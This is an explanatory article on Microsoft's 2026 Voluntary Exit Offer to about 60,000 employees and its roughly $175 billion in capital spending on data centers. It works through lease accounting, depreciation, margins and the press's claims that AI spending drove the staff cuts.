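# Microsoft's AI Data-Center Spending and Its 2026 Employee Buyouts

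## The buyout offer and the accounting terms needed to judge it

On October 26, 2026, Microsoft offered about 60,000 employees severance if they chose to leave. Severance is the pay and benefits a company normally gives to people it lays off. Microsoft called this the Voluntary Exit Offer, and most news outlets called it a buyout.

Microsoft made the offer in a year of very heavy spending on data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. It expects to spend about $175 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment in 2026, and many reports mentioned the spending and the buyouts together. ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), for instance, says Microsoft is offering the buyouts "as" it spends heavily on AI. That could mean only that both happened in the same year, or that Microsoft is trimming payroll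 to free money for chips, or that software now does work that people used to do. Microsoft rejects at least the last explanation. OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said AI is not driving the buyouts.

### What Microsoft offered

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, announced the terms in a memo to staff, *Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer*, which the company also posted on its blog. The offer is open to staff in the United States, Canada, Britain and India who are at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale and whose team takes part. The scale starts at 59 for entry-level staff (John, 2026, *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*). The eligible levels include general managers and some people with the title of vice president, but not corporate vice presidents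 (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft buyouts*).

The heads of Microsoft's businesses decide which teams take part. The sales organization is excluded, for example, while some of the teams that build AI products are included. Employees on participating teams face few other conditions. Stan reports that Microsoft set no minimum age or length of service and does not consider performance. Those employees decide for themselves whether to take the offer, so Microsoft cannot choose which individuals leave, as it can in a layoff.

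On the day of the announcement, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer* that the package is equivalent to Microsoft's standard severance. It consists of base pay that rises with seniority and years of service, healthcare for a fixed period, help with finding new work, and continued vesting of stock. Vesting is the process by which promised shares become the employee's own, usually over several years. The details vary by country. Volunteers get no premium over employees who are laid off, so someone who fears a layoff next year gains certainty by accepting, but probably not much money.

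Employees have until the first week of December to decide, and those who accept leave on December 31.

About 60,000 employees are eligible for the buyout, or about 27% of the 223,000 people Microsoft employed at the end of June. The company expects fewer than 5% of those eligible to accept, which would be under 3,000 people, or at most a little over 1% of the workforce. The subheading of GamingBolt's *Microsoft is Providing a "Voluntary Exit Offer" to Around 60,000 Employees* raises the prospect of layoffs affecting almost a quarter of the workforce, which nothing in the terms supports. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, calculates 18,000 departures, or 8% of staff, by applying the roughly 30% uptake of an earlier Microsoft buyout to the new group. The earlier buyout went to a very different group of people on better terms, so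 there is little reason to expect the same rate again.

### The other staff reductions of 2026

That earlier buyout was the voluntary retirement program Microsoft announced on April 23. Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI* (2026) describes it as the first such program in the company's 51-year history. It was open to US employees up to the rank of senior director whose age and years of service added up to at least 70 (for example, a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company). Staff on sales incentive plans could not apply. Eligible employees were to receive the details on May 7 and then have 30 days to decide.

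Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) estimates that about 8,750 people qualified, which is 7% of the 125,000 people Microsoft employed in the US in June 2025. The 7% figure came from a person familiar with the plan. More than 30% of those eligible accepted. Millward puts the number of retirees at around 3,000, which would make the rate closer to a third.

OPB reports that Microsoft made the spring terms more generous than the autumn ones to encourage people to accept, and that it expects lower uptake this time partly because the new terms are less generous. TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Offer* reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected the spring program to cost $900 million. Divided among 3,000 people, that would be $300,000 each. The true average was probably lower, because Microsoft said in July that the program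 had cost less than expected.

Layoffs followed on July 6. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman told staff that Microsoft was eliminating around 4,800 roles, about 2.1% of its global workforce, mostly in the commercial business and in Xbox, the video-game division. Coleman listed the retirement program among the ways Microsoft tries to avoid job cuts, along with moving more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, and wrote that the company would "continue exploring similar approaches". The October offer is one such approach. Buyouts and layoffs are therefore partly substitutes at Microsoft, and low uptake in December might mean more layoffs later. Coleman warned in July that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes.

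Xbox head Asha Sharma planned to eliminate about 3,200 positions over the financial year that began in July, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*. Xbox cut only about 1,600 of those on July 6, with the rest to follow. By late October it had made another round of cuts, which GamingBolt puts at 268 jobs.

Microsoft then made the Voluntary Exit Offer on a Monday, two days before it reported its quarterly results. Before anyone had accepted the offer, the retirements and job cuts of 2026 already totaled roughly 8,000 people, or between 3% and 4% of the workforce.

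Microsoft also hires, so subtracting that number from 223,000 would not give its current size. Its headcount fell by 5,000 in the year to June 2026, as Millward notes, but it cut 9,000 jobs in July 2025, at the start of that year. It must therefore have hired at least 4,000 people during the year, and more than that once ordinary resignations are counted.

### How equipment and pay reach the accounts

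Companies account for equipment and employee pay differently, so the claim that the buyouts are "paying for" data centers can be true in one sense and badly wrong in another.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. The $175 billion is capex, in which Microsoft also counts finance leases (long rentals that resemble purchases). In Microsoft's accounts, operating expenses are the costs of research, sales and administration, including much of its employee pay.

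Server purchases and pay reduce profit at different times. If a company buys servers that it will use for six years, accounting rules require it to spread the price over those years, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. Most pay counts against profit in the year the employee earns it, although the cost of stock awards is spread over the vesting period. The table compares a $60 million purchase of servers with a group of employees paid a total of $10 million a year.

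| | Servers: cash paid | Servers: charge against profit | Staff: cash paid | Staff: charge against profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $60 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total over six years | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |

The totals are the same but the timing differs, which affects two common measures of a company's health in opposite ways.

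Operating margin is operating income (revenue minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation) as a share of revenue. Free cash flow is the cash the business brings in minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. Depreciation lowers operating margin but has no direct effect on free cash flow, because the company already paid for the servers when it bought them.

A hypothetical company has revenue of $100 million a year and running costs of $60 million, all in cash, and pays no tax. Its operating income is $40 million, its operating margin is 40%, and its free cash flow is $40 million. It then buys the servers, which bring in no extra revenue in their first year. That year, depreciation of $10 million reduces the operating margin to 30%, while free cash flow falls by the full $60 million purchase price, to minus $20 million.

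The company responds by cutting $10 million from its pay bill. The margin returns to 40%, its level before the server purchase, but free cash flow only improves to minus $10 million. **The pay cut offsets the servers' entire effect on that year's profit, but covers only a sixth of the cash spent on them.** Someone who says that staff cuts fund equipment should specify whether they mean profit or cash, because a saving that is small relative to the purchase price can still raise the margin substantially.

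The example makes the pay cut look more effective than it would be if the company kept buying servers. If it bought another $60 million of them every year, depreciation would be $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second, and $60 million by the sixth. A single pay cut of $10 million would offset the first $10 million increase but none of the later ones. A company in the middle of a long building program faces the same kind of rising depreciation, because much of what it spends this year will be deducted from profits in later years.

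Microsoft records most of its data-center depreciation, and some pay, such as that of support staff, in cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. Cost of revenue is separate from operating expenses, so a fall in operating expenses is little guide to what the data centers cost. Operating margin is the better place to look for a trade between staff and equipment because it reflects both costs.

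Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July 1 to June 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on July 1, 2026. The results that followed the buyout announcement were for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, July to September. The $175 billion is for calendar 2026, which combines the second half of fiscal 2026 with the first half of fiscal 2027, so it doesn't cover the same months as a figure for either fiscal year.

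Employees who accept the Voluntary Exit Offer stay on the payroll until December 31, the last day of both calendar 2026 and the second quarter of fiscal 2027. Under US accounting rules, a company generally records the cost of voluntary severance once employees have accepted, which puts most of that cost in the same quarter. The savings in pay start in January, so the buyouts save essentially nothing in calendar 2026, the year of the $175 billion, and add a cost to that year's accounts.

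## What the $175 billion figure counts

The $175 billion figure, which many reports cited alongside the buyouts, was Microsoft's July forecast of its capital expenditures for calendar 2026. The forecast had been about $190 billion in April, and Microsoft lowered it again to about $170 billion on October 28, two days after offering the buyouts. Microsoft's building plans hardly changed. Most of the decrease came from a change in how the company classifies rented buildings, and the rest came from late deliveries by suppliers.

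### Three forecasts for one year

All three forecasts come from earnings calls, on which executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. On April 29, Microsoft said it expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. Hood attributed about $25 billion of this, or about 13%, to higher component prices.

The April forecast implied that spending would rise steeply during the year. Microsoft had spent $31.9 billion in the first three months and expected to spend a little over $40 billion in the next three. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, pointed out that this left perhaps $120 billion for the second half and asked whether Microsoft could obtain that much equipment. Hood replied that she felt good about it, partly because much of the increase would go to chips and storage, which Microsoft can install fairly quickly.

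On July 29 she lowered the forecast to about $175 billion. According to the transcript from Microsoft (2026), she attributed the whole reduction to an accounting change and said the company's investment expectations for the year were otherwise unchanged. The October reduction was instead due to late deliveries. The last column of the table adds back the $15 billion that the accounting change removed.

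| Earnings call | Forecast for calendar 2026 | Reason for the change | Forecast on April's accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | $190 billion | | $190 billion |
| July 29 | $175 billion | Some building leases no longer count as capex | $190 billion |
| October 28 | $170 billion | Suppliers delivered capacity late | $185 billion |

On a constant definition, then, the forecast fell by about $5 billion between April and October, or less than 3%.

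### Why a longer building life lowered the forecast

Microsoft rents many of its data centers. US accounting rules require a company to classify each long rental as either a finance lease or an operating lease when it begins. A finance lease is close to a purchase, because the tenant uses up most of the asset's value. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex when the lease begins, even though it will pay the rent over many years. It doesn't count operating leases as capex.

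One test separating the two classes compares the length of the lease with the remaining life of the asset. A lease that covers the major part of that life is a finance lease, and under the rules, 75% is a reasonable cutoff. The longer a company expects a building to last, the smaller the share of its life a given lease covers.

Until June 2026, Microsoft assumed that its data centers and offices would last up to 15 years. From July 1, it assumed 25 years. The table shows how the change affects a hypothetical 15-year lease on a new data center with rent of $100 million a year.

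| | Building expected to last 15 years | Building expected to last 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the building's life that the lease covers | 100% | 60% |
| Class of lease | Finance lease | Operating lease |
| Amount added to capex when the lease begins | About $1.07 billion | $0 |
| Rent paid each year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Rent paid over 15 years | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

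The building and the rent are the same in both columns. The $1.07 billion is the present value of the rent, meaning what 15 yearly payments are worth today after allowing for interest at 4.5%. That is the average rate for Microsoft's finance leases in its fiscal 2026 annual report.

With a 75% cutoff, the change affects leases on new buildings that run for about 11 to 19 years. A 10-year lease was already an operating lease, and a 20-year lease is still a finance lease. A lease also counts as a finance lease if it meets any one of several other tests, such as whether the rent adds up to nearly the whole value of the building. The example assumes that the lease meets none of these. So the change reduced the number of finance leases but did not eliminate them. Microsoft began $7.4 billion of them between July and September, the first quarter under the new assumption, compared with $5.6 billion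 in the previous quarter.

The new assumption applies only to leases that begin after June, so the whole $15 billion reduction falls in the second half of 2026. The reduction is larger than the $10.3 billion of finance leases that Microsoft began in the first half, so the April forecast must have included a large jump in leased buildings. The 2026 total also mixes two methods, because January to June uses the old assumption and July to December uses the new one.

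This makes comparisons with other companies unreliable. A week before the July call, Google's parent company Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as CFO Dive reported. Microsoft's revision then widened the gap between the two forecasts by $15 billion, though Microsoft planned to build as much as before.

The change could make heavy spending look lighter, but Hood said it reflected Microsoft's experience with its buildings and how long it expects to use them. Dan Romanoff, who follows Microsoft for the research firm Morningstar, wrote in a note to clients quoted by CFO Dive, "We do not view this as controversial." Hood also expected only a minimal benefit to operating income in fiscal 2027, so the change does little for reported profit in the near term. She gave no breakdown of the $15 billion, and outsiders have to take her word that the underlying plan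 stayed the same. I see no strong reason to doubt it, since she announced the change and its effect openly.

Rent on an operating lease counts against profit evenly over the lease. It also reduces operating cash flow, and so lowers free cash flow each year. With a finance lease, Microsoft records part of each payment as repayment of debt, which free cash flow excludes. Classifying a lease as operating instead of finance therefore lowers capex when the lease begins and lowers free cash flow in the years that follow.

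### The late deliveries behind the October cut

In July, Hood forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the quarter from July to September. Actual capex was $45.2 billion. In the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she explained that some capacity Microsoft expected from third parties had arrived late. These suppliers fill data centers with GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) and rent the computing power to larger companies. Some of the contracts will now start in the second half of fiscal 2027 (January to June 2027).

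The quarter fell about $5 billion short of Hood's forecast, and she cut the forecast for the year by the same amount, so Microsoft evidently does not expect to make up the shortfall by December.

A late rental can reduce a year's capital expenditure because a rental of chips can also be a finance lease. Microsoft expects its servers and network equipment to last two to six years, so a five-year contract would cover most of the life of even the most durable machines. Microsoft counts the lease's full value when the contract starts, so if the start slips from December to January, all of it moves into the next year's total. The longer assumed life applies only to buildings, so it doesn't remove rented chips from capital expenditure.

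Some outside evidence points to delay. IREN, which supplies Microsoft with AI computing, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. If that review led Microsoft to cancel contracts, some of the $5 billion might never be spent. But Hood said the capacity was postponed and that customers still wanted more computing power than Microsoft could supply.

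Hood's explanation suggests that Microsoft would have spent the $5 billion in 2026 if its suppliers had been ready. The cut therefore does not appear to be an effort to save money, even though it came soon after the buyout offer.

### Adding up the quarters

The October forecast is easy to check, because Microsoft has reported three of the year's four quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
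|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.9 billion |
| April to June | $41.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.8 billion |
| July to September | $45.2 billion | $7.4 billion | $39.4 billion |
| October to December (forecast) | More than $50 billion | | |
| Total | More than $168.1 billion | | |

To reach $170 billion, Microsoft would need to spend $51.9 billion in the last quarter, which fits Hood's forecast of "over $50 billion".

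Microsoft's capex differs from the cash it spends in a given period. In the first nine months of 2026, capex was $118.1 billion, including $17.7 billion in finance leases, which Microsoft pays off over years. Without those leases, capex was $100.4 billion, but Microsoft paid $106.1 billion in cash for property and equipment. The difference of about $5.7 billion came from the timing between receiving equipment and paying for it.

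Hood gave the $175 billion figure for calendar 2026, but some reports mistakenly assign it to fiscal 2027. She gave no dollar figure for fiscal 2027 on the July and October calls. In July she said that capex that year would be higher than in fiscal 2026, and in October that it would accelerate in the second half of the fiscal year. The first half should come to more than $95 billion. If the second half only matched it, the total for fiscal 2027 would exceed $190 billion, so the mistaken reports probably understate that year's spending.

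The $175 billion also differs from the $145.3 billion that Microsoft spent in fiscal 2026, which ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the first quarter (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), then $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41.0 billion in the next three. The last two quarters also fall in calendar 2026, so adding the fiscal 2026 total to the calendar 2026 forecast would count $72.9 billion twice.

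### What the money buys

Most of the money goes to short-lived assets, Microsoft's term for equipment it replaces after a few years. These are mainly GPUs and general-purpose processors (CPUs). The rest goes to long-lived assets such as data-center sites and buildings.

Short-lived assets made up roughly half of capex in the quarter to September 2025, two-thirds in the first two quarters of 2026, and three-quarters in the quarter to September 2026. Quarterly spending on them rose from about $17 billion to about $34 billion over that year.

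The latest increase in short-lived assets' share of capex may be due more to accounting than to purchasing. Removing building leases from capex makes chips a larger part of the total, even if Microsoft buys no more of them. If half of the $15 billion reclassification fell in the September quarter, capex without the reclassification would have been $52.7 billion and the short-lived share about 64%, close to the two-thirds of the previous quarters. The reclassification does not affect the increase in dollars spent on short-lived assets, although part of that increase reflects higher prices for memory and storage.

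Headlines often call the whole amount AI spending. It is Microsoft's capex for the entire company, which includes offices, replacements for worn-out servers, and processors for customers who are not using AI at all. Hood said in July that customers were building products on both AI and non-AI infrastructure, and on none of the three calls did she give a separate figure for AI. **AI is the main reason that the total has grown so fast, but $175 billion is an upper limit on Microsoft's AI capex under its own definition, not a measure of it.**

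The mix also affects how easily Microsoft could cut back. Hood told analysts in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of chips, which are its largest expense and have fairly short lead times. It could also delay construction, or leave buildings partly empty for a while.

Its contracts limit that freedom. At the end of June, Microsoft had purchase commitments of $194.1 billion, mostly for data centers, of which $169.0 billion was due within a year. They include take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay whether or not it takes the goods. Microsoft had also committed $34.6 billion to construction. Much of this will become capex as equipment arrives and work is finished, so adding it to the forecasts would count some spending twice. Still, Microsoft had arranged a large part of the coming year's spending about four months before it offered the buyouts.

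### The leases outside the total

The largest omission from the $175 billion is $329.1 billion in leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun at the end of June 2026. Most are for data centers. They will start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last from one to 20 years. Some depend on conditions that the parties still have to meet.

A year earlier the equivalent figure was $92.7 billion. BTW Media warns against treating the $236.4 billion increase as the value of new leases signed during the year. Some older leases began in the meantime and were no longer counted, and Microsoft may have revised or canceled others. Even so, the total more than tripled in a year, which points to a very large expansion in rented capacity.

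Adding the $329.1 billion to the $175 billion would not give Microsoft's spending, because the $329.1 billion is the full rent over the life of every lease that has not begun. The annual report lists $443.5 billion in total future lease payments, before any discount for interest. Leases that have already begun account for $114.4 billion of that, which leaves the same $329.1 billion for those that have not. The 15-year lease in the earlier example would add $1.5 billion to this figure, but would add $1.07 billion to capex as a finance lease and nothing as an operating lease.

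Microsoft expected to pay only about 6% of this $329.1 billion in rent in fiscal 2027. It expected to pay $32.4 billion on all its leases that year, including $13.2 billion on those already running, which leaves about $19 billion for leases that had not begun.

When these leases begin, Microsoft will add the ones it classes as finance leases to capex. Fewer of the building leases will be in that group after the July change. Microsoft's reported capex could therefore grow more slowly over the next few years while the company occupies far more data-center space, and the cost of that space would appear as rent.

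## The view that AI spending is pushing Microsoft to cut staff costs

A common explanation for the buyouts is that Microsoft has to save on staff because it spends so much on AI. Its accounts partly support this. The cost of providing its products is growing faster than its revenue, largely because of data centers, and Microsoft has protected its profit margin by letting operating expenses, which include much of its employees' pay, grow far more slowly. But the evidence that this pressure led to the October offer is circumstantial, and many of the press reports that hint at a link only mention the spending and the buyouts together.

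### What the press reports claim

The October reports differ considerably in what they claim. ABC News links the buyouts to the AI spending only with the word "as", and Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, only with "amid", so neither claims that the spending caused the buyouts. CBS News' *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI* (2026) adds that the company is trying to shed workers, which describes its aim but not its reason.

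Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, writes that Microsoft has been cutting headcount "to trim costs" while investing billions in AI data centers. The word "while" leaves open whether the data-center spending is the reason for the cost cutting. Herrera later writes that other tech giants have also reduced their workforces in response to rising expenses, which implies that Microsoft did so too. The article doesn't cite an executive, a document or an analyst for this motive.

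The Seattle Times also gave a motive in a story republished by Bramwell (2026) in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake*, which describes Microsoft as trying to control labor costs while avoiding layoffs. A company could have that aim without building data centers. The reporter, Alex Halverson, had connected cost-cutting to AI spending more directly in April, when Microsoft announced the voluntary retirement program. Halverson's *Microsoft offers buyouts for longtime employees* described a company in the middle of a spending spree on AI infrastructure and "looking to cut costs where it can".

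A headline comes closest to naming AI spending as the cause: Tom's Hardware's *60,000 Microsoft employees offered voluntary buyouts as AI buildout costs bite*.

The reporters who state a motive may be right, since people who cover a company closely often learn things they can't attribute. But readers can't check the claim from a phrase such as "to trim costs". A budget showing that Microsoft cut jobs to pay for chips would be good evidence, as would an executive describing such a decision. Without either, the case rests on Microsoft's financial accounts and on what Hood has told analysts.

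### How data-center spending could lead to staff cuts

Data-center spending raises depreciation, most of which goes into cost of revenue. If cost of revenue grows faster than revenue, the operating margin falls unless slower growth in operating expenses makes up the difference. Microsoft can't undo the depreciation on servers it has already installed, so managers who want to protect the margin have to hold down costs they can still change, and pay is one of the largest of these.

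The table splits each $100 of Microsoft's revenue into costs and profit to show how much of this is visible in its results. The 2026 figures come from the results and forecasts in the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, and the 2025 figures follow from the growth rates Hood gave on the same call.

| Per $100 of revenue | July–Sept. 2025 | July–Sept. 2026 | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | Oct.–Dec. 2026 (forecast) |
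|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $31 | $32 | $32 | $34 |
| Operating expenses | $20 | $18 | $21 | $19 |
| Operating income | $49 | $50 | $47 | $47 |

In the September quarter, cost of revenue took about $1 more of every $100 in revenue than a year earlier, but operating expenses took about $2 less, so the operating margin rose. For the December quarter, Hood forecasts that cost of revenue will take $2 more and operating expenses about $2 less. The decrease would not quite offset the increase, and she expects the margin to slip slightly.

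Slow growth in operating expenses is therefore worth a lot to Microsoft. If these expenses had grown as fast as revenue in the September quarter, they would have been about $2 billion higher, and the operating margin would have been between 47% and 48% instead of 50%.

Hood has linked the pressure to AI. In April she said that gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) had fallen because of investment in AI infrastructure and growing use of AI products. In July she said processors and AI chips were driving cost of revenue. By October she put more weight on the rising share of sales from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which earns a lower margin than the company's software. The two explanations overlap because customers rent much of the new equipment through Azure.

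The margin outlook has also worsened. In April, Hood expected the operating margin to rise by about one percentage point in fiscal 2026. In July, she forecast that it would fall by less than a point in fiscal 2027. Managers have a clear reason to control staff costs because depreciation is rising and they have told investors to expect only a small decline in the margin.

However, the same numbers have a more ordinary explanation. Operating expenses rose 6% in the September quarter but shrank as a share of revenue because revenue rose 19%. That is common in a fast-growing company, with or without data centers, because selling 19% more computing power doesn't take 19% more lawyers and accountants. In October, Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked Hood how Microsoft could sustain a margin of nearly 50%. She first replied that "the best solution here is revenue growth",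 then discussed efficiency and choosing carefully what to spend on.

Microsoft could also protect its margin by buying fewer chips. But while demand exceeds supply, that would reduce sales, so holding down pay is the cheaper choice for most teams.

### Computing power and pay in the same budget

AI spending can also affect staff numbers more directly, through operating expenses rather than depreciation in cost of revenue. Microsoft counts the computing power its researchers and engineers use to develop products as an operating expense, along with their pay. On all three calls, Hood named both this research computing and "talent" among the reasons operating expenses were growing. If managers limit the growth of total operating expenses, spending more on computing leaves less for staff.

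Suppose a company has operating expenses of $100 million, of which $10 million is research computing and $90 million is pay. It limits growth in the total to 7% next year, which allows $107 million. If the cost of computing rises by half, to $15 million, $92 million is left for pay, an increase of just over 2%. If average pay per person rises by 4%, the company can afford about 2% fewer employees.

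These numbers are invented, and Hood did not say on any of the calls how much Microsoft spends on research computing. But the example shows that **AI spending could reduce headcount at a company with plenty of cash and a rising total budget** if the company limits operating expenses and its computing bill grows faster than the limit. This is a better argument than the claim that Microsoft needs the money from salaries to buy data centers.

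Microsoft's results fit the pattern. In the quarter to June 2026, operating expenses were 10% higher than a year earlier while headcount was 2% lower, so operating expenses per employee rose by about 12%. Computing accounted for only part of that increase, because the quarter also included severance and write-downs at Xbox and part of the cost of the voluntary retirement program. Pay per employee may also have risen.

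### What Hood has said about headcount and operating expenses

Hood has forecast a smaller workforce only once on the three calls, in April. The table sets out her statements in order.

| Earnings call | Headcount | Growth in operating expenses, latest quarter | Forecast growth in operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Lower than a year earlier, and expected to fall again | 9% | Mid to high single digits in fiscal 2027 |
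| July 29 | 2% lower than a year earlier | 10% | Mid to high single digits in fiscal 2027 |
| October 28 | No figure or forecast | 6% | 9% in October to December |

According to Microsoft's transcript, Hood's stated reason in April was that "we continue to evolve how we operate to increase our pace and agility". She did not mention cost. In her next sentence, she forecast higher operating expenses because of research and development, including AI computing, data and talent. Supporters of the cost view can fairly point out that she mentioned fewer employees and more AI spending together, but she did not say that reducing staff would pay for the AI spending.

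News outlets disagree about the period this forecast covered. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) reports that headcount would shrink in calendar 2027, while The Seattle Times (2026) reports "in the next year". Hood introduced her remarks with "as we look to the next fiscal year", so the forecast was for fiscal 2027.

The buyouts and the layoffs of July 2026 both contribute to the reduction Hood forecast for fiscal 2027. Employees who accept the Voluntary Exit Offer leave on December 31, 2026, in the middle of that fiscal year. If Hood had meant calendar 2027, all of those people would have left before the period began, and she would have been predicting further reductions.

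Hood's forecast of a smaller workforce also came six months before the October offer, which makes the offer look more like one step in a continuing effort than a response to a sudden need for money. SiliconANGLE treats the smaller workforce as a way to reduce costs in other areas after Microsoft announced capital spending of $190 billion, well above the $154.6 billion that analysts had expected. That is a reasonable inference from two announcements on the same call, but Hood did not make the connection herself.

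In July, Hood repeated the forecast for operating expenses but not the one for headcount, according to the Microsoft transcript. Operating expenses grew by 6% in the September quarter, less than the 7% to 8% she had forecast, so Microsoft either held them down more than planned or spent some of the money later than expected.

Hood mentioned the offer once on October 28, when she said her cost forecasts for the December quarter included an estimate for it, but she did not give the amount. The offer therefore contributes to the 9% growth she expects in operating expenses that quarter. In her answer to Thill, she said Microsoft wanted operating expenses to go "toward building the new thing or providing security and quality". That describes a company moving money between activities. It could mean cutting some jobs to pay for computing, but it could equally mean cutting jobs on old products to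 hire for new ones.

### Google, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft's largest rivals in AI infrastructure also reduced their staff, as one would expect if heavy spending pushes companies to cut jobs.

In June 2026, Google offered buyouts to selected employees, according to Herrera. Amazon laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026, and has since cut jobs in divisions such as Stores. EMARKETER's *Microsoft to trim workforce with voluntary buyouts while channeling billions into AI* reports that Meta cut 1,500 jobs in January from Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division. On April 23, the day Microsoft announced its retirement program, Meta told staff that it would cut about 8,000 more, or 10% of its workforce, starting on May 20. It would also leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to Fortune (2026).

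| Company | Forecast capex for 2026 | Staff reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion (spring) | About 30,000 layoffs from late 2025 to early 2026, then further cuts |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion (July) | Buyouts for selected employees in June |
| Microsoft | $170 billion (October) | Retirement program, 4,800 job cuts in July, October offer |
| Meta | Up to $135 billion (spring) | 1,500 job cuts in January, about 8,000 from May |

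Meta has the clearest reported link between job cuts and AI spending. Munis (2026), in *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year*, reports that Meta meant its cuts to improve efficiency and offset its AI spending. Munis is paraphrasing Meta, not quoting it, but the report attributes to Meta the same trade-off that people suspect at Microsoft. Herrera attributes the cuts at Google and Amazon to rising expenses but does not quote either company on its reasons.

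Meta's case shows that the idea is realistic, because a large, profitable company reportedly treated staff cuts as a way to free up money for AI spending. But it is only weak evidence about Microsoft. Meta laid off a tenth of its staff and closed thousands of vacancies, which saves a large and predictable amount. Microsoft made a voluntary offer that it expects few people to accept, so any savings are smaller and harder to predict.

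The pattern across the four companies is also weaker evidence than it looks. They compete for the same customers and employees, answer to many of the same investors, and gained access to the same AI tools at about the same time. Any of these could lead them to cut staff at the same time. Job losses also extended well beyond the biggest builders of data centers. Tech companies laid off about 92,000 people between January and late April 2026, according to Munis. Even if that total included all 39,500 jobs at Amazon and Meta described above, more than half of the layoffs were elsewhere, and very few other companies spend on this scale. However, Munis says tech companies in general want to cut overhead and invest heavily in AI, so a milder version of the same pressure may apply to many of them.

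None of this coverage includes the better comparison, which would be between the four companies and similar ones that build few data centers, to see which group cut more.

### The prediction of 18,000 departures

Some commentators expect the October offer to lead to much larger cuts. Dare Obasanjo, who writes about the technology industry on social media, argued that Microsoft "needs 18,000 people to leave the company" and will lay people off if they don't. Tsai (2026) collected his posts in *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue*.

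Obasanjo reached this figure as Millward did, by applying the spring program's uptake of about 30% to the October offer, even though the spring terms were more generous and went to long-serving staff. Herrera says the October package in the United States can be as little as eight weeks' pay plus benefits. A 35-year-old engineer with a mortgage has much less reason to accept it than a 60-year-old had to accept the spring terms.

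Similar programs at other large tech companies are more relevant precedents. When Fortune asked how many people would take the October offer, a Microsoft spokesperson cited those programs' acceptance rates of 3% to 5% of eligible employees. At those rates, 1,800 to 3,000 out of 60,000 people would leave, at most a sixth of Obasanjo's number.

Obasanjo's argument would fail even if 30% were a good estimate, because a prediction that 18,000 people would accept a buyout is not evidence that Microsoft needs that many to leave. To show a need, he would have to calculate how many departures were required to meet something like a savings target or a planned headcount. Hood's forecasts include neither. She expects operating expenses to keep growing, and in April she predicted that headcount would fall but didn't say by how much.

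Obasanjo's broader worry about layoffs is more reasonable, since the spring buyouts did not prevent the July job cuts. He later added that a buyout followed by layoffs prolongs the disruption, and that the best employees are the most likely to leave because they can find other jobs. If he is right about who leaves, an offer open to anyone on a participating team is a clumsy way to save money, since Microsoft may have to replace some of the people who accept.

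## Microsoft's explanation: putting staff where it wants them

Microsoft says the offer is meant to help people who were already thinking of leaving and to let its businesses adjust their staffing, and that it does not aim to shrink the company much. Some evidence supports this, since the terms are too modest to attract many people and Microsoft has kept hiring through several rounds of layoffs. But the explanation is general enough to fit almost any choice of teams, and at Xbox the offer is probably also part of a July plan to cut jobs.

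### The stated purpose

Coleman's memo of October 26 gives two purposes for the offer. Employees "who may be considering a future outside the company" can leave with support, and participating organizations get "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs". Millward points out that Coleman did not mention AI. Coleman described the offer as something new that Microsoft would learn from.

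A spokesperson told John more bluntly, "We want the right talent in the right places." The spokesperson added that Microsoft wanted "engaged talent" and would never want all 60,000 people to leave.

A voluntary offer is a poor tool for putting talent in the right places, because vacancies appear wherever people want to leave. The offer also cannot move anyone from one team to another. People who accept it cannot be rehired for two years, according to the financial planning firm Avier Advisors, cited in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer* (Ingham, 2026). Microsoft moves people between teams through internal transfers, which covered more than 4,000 people in the year to July.

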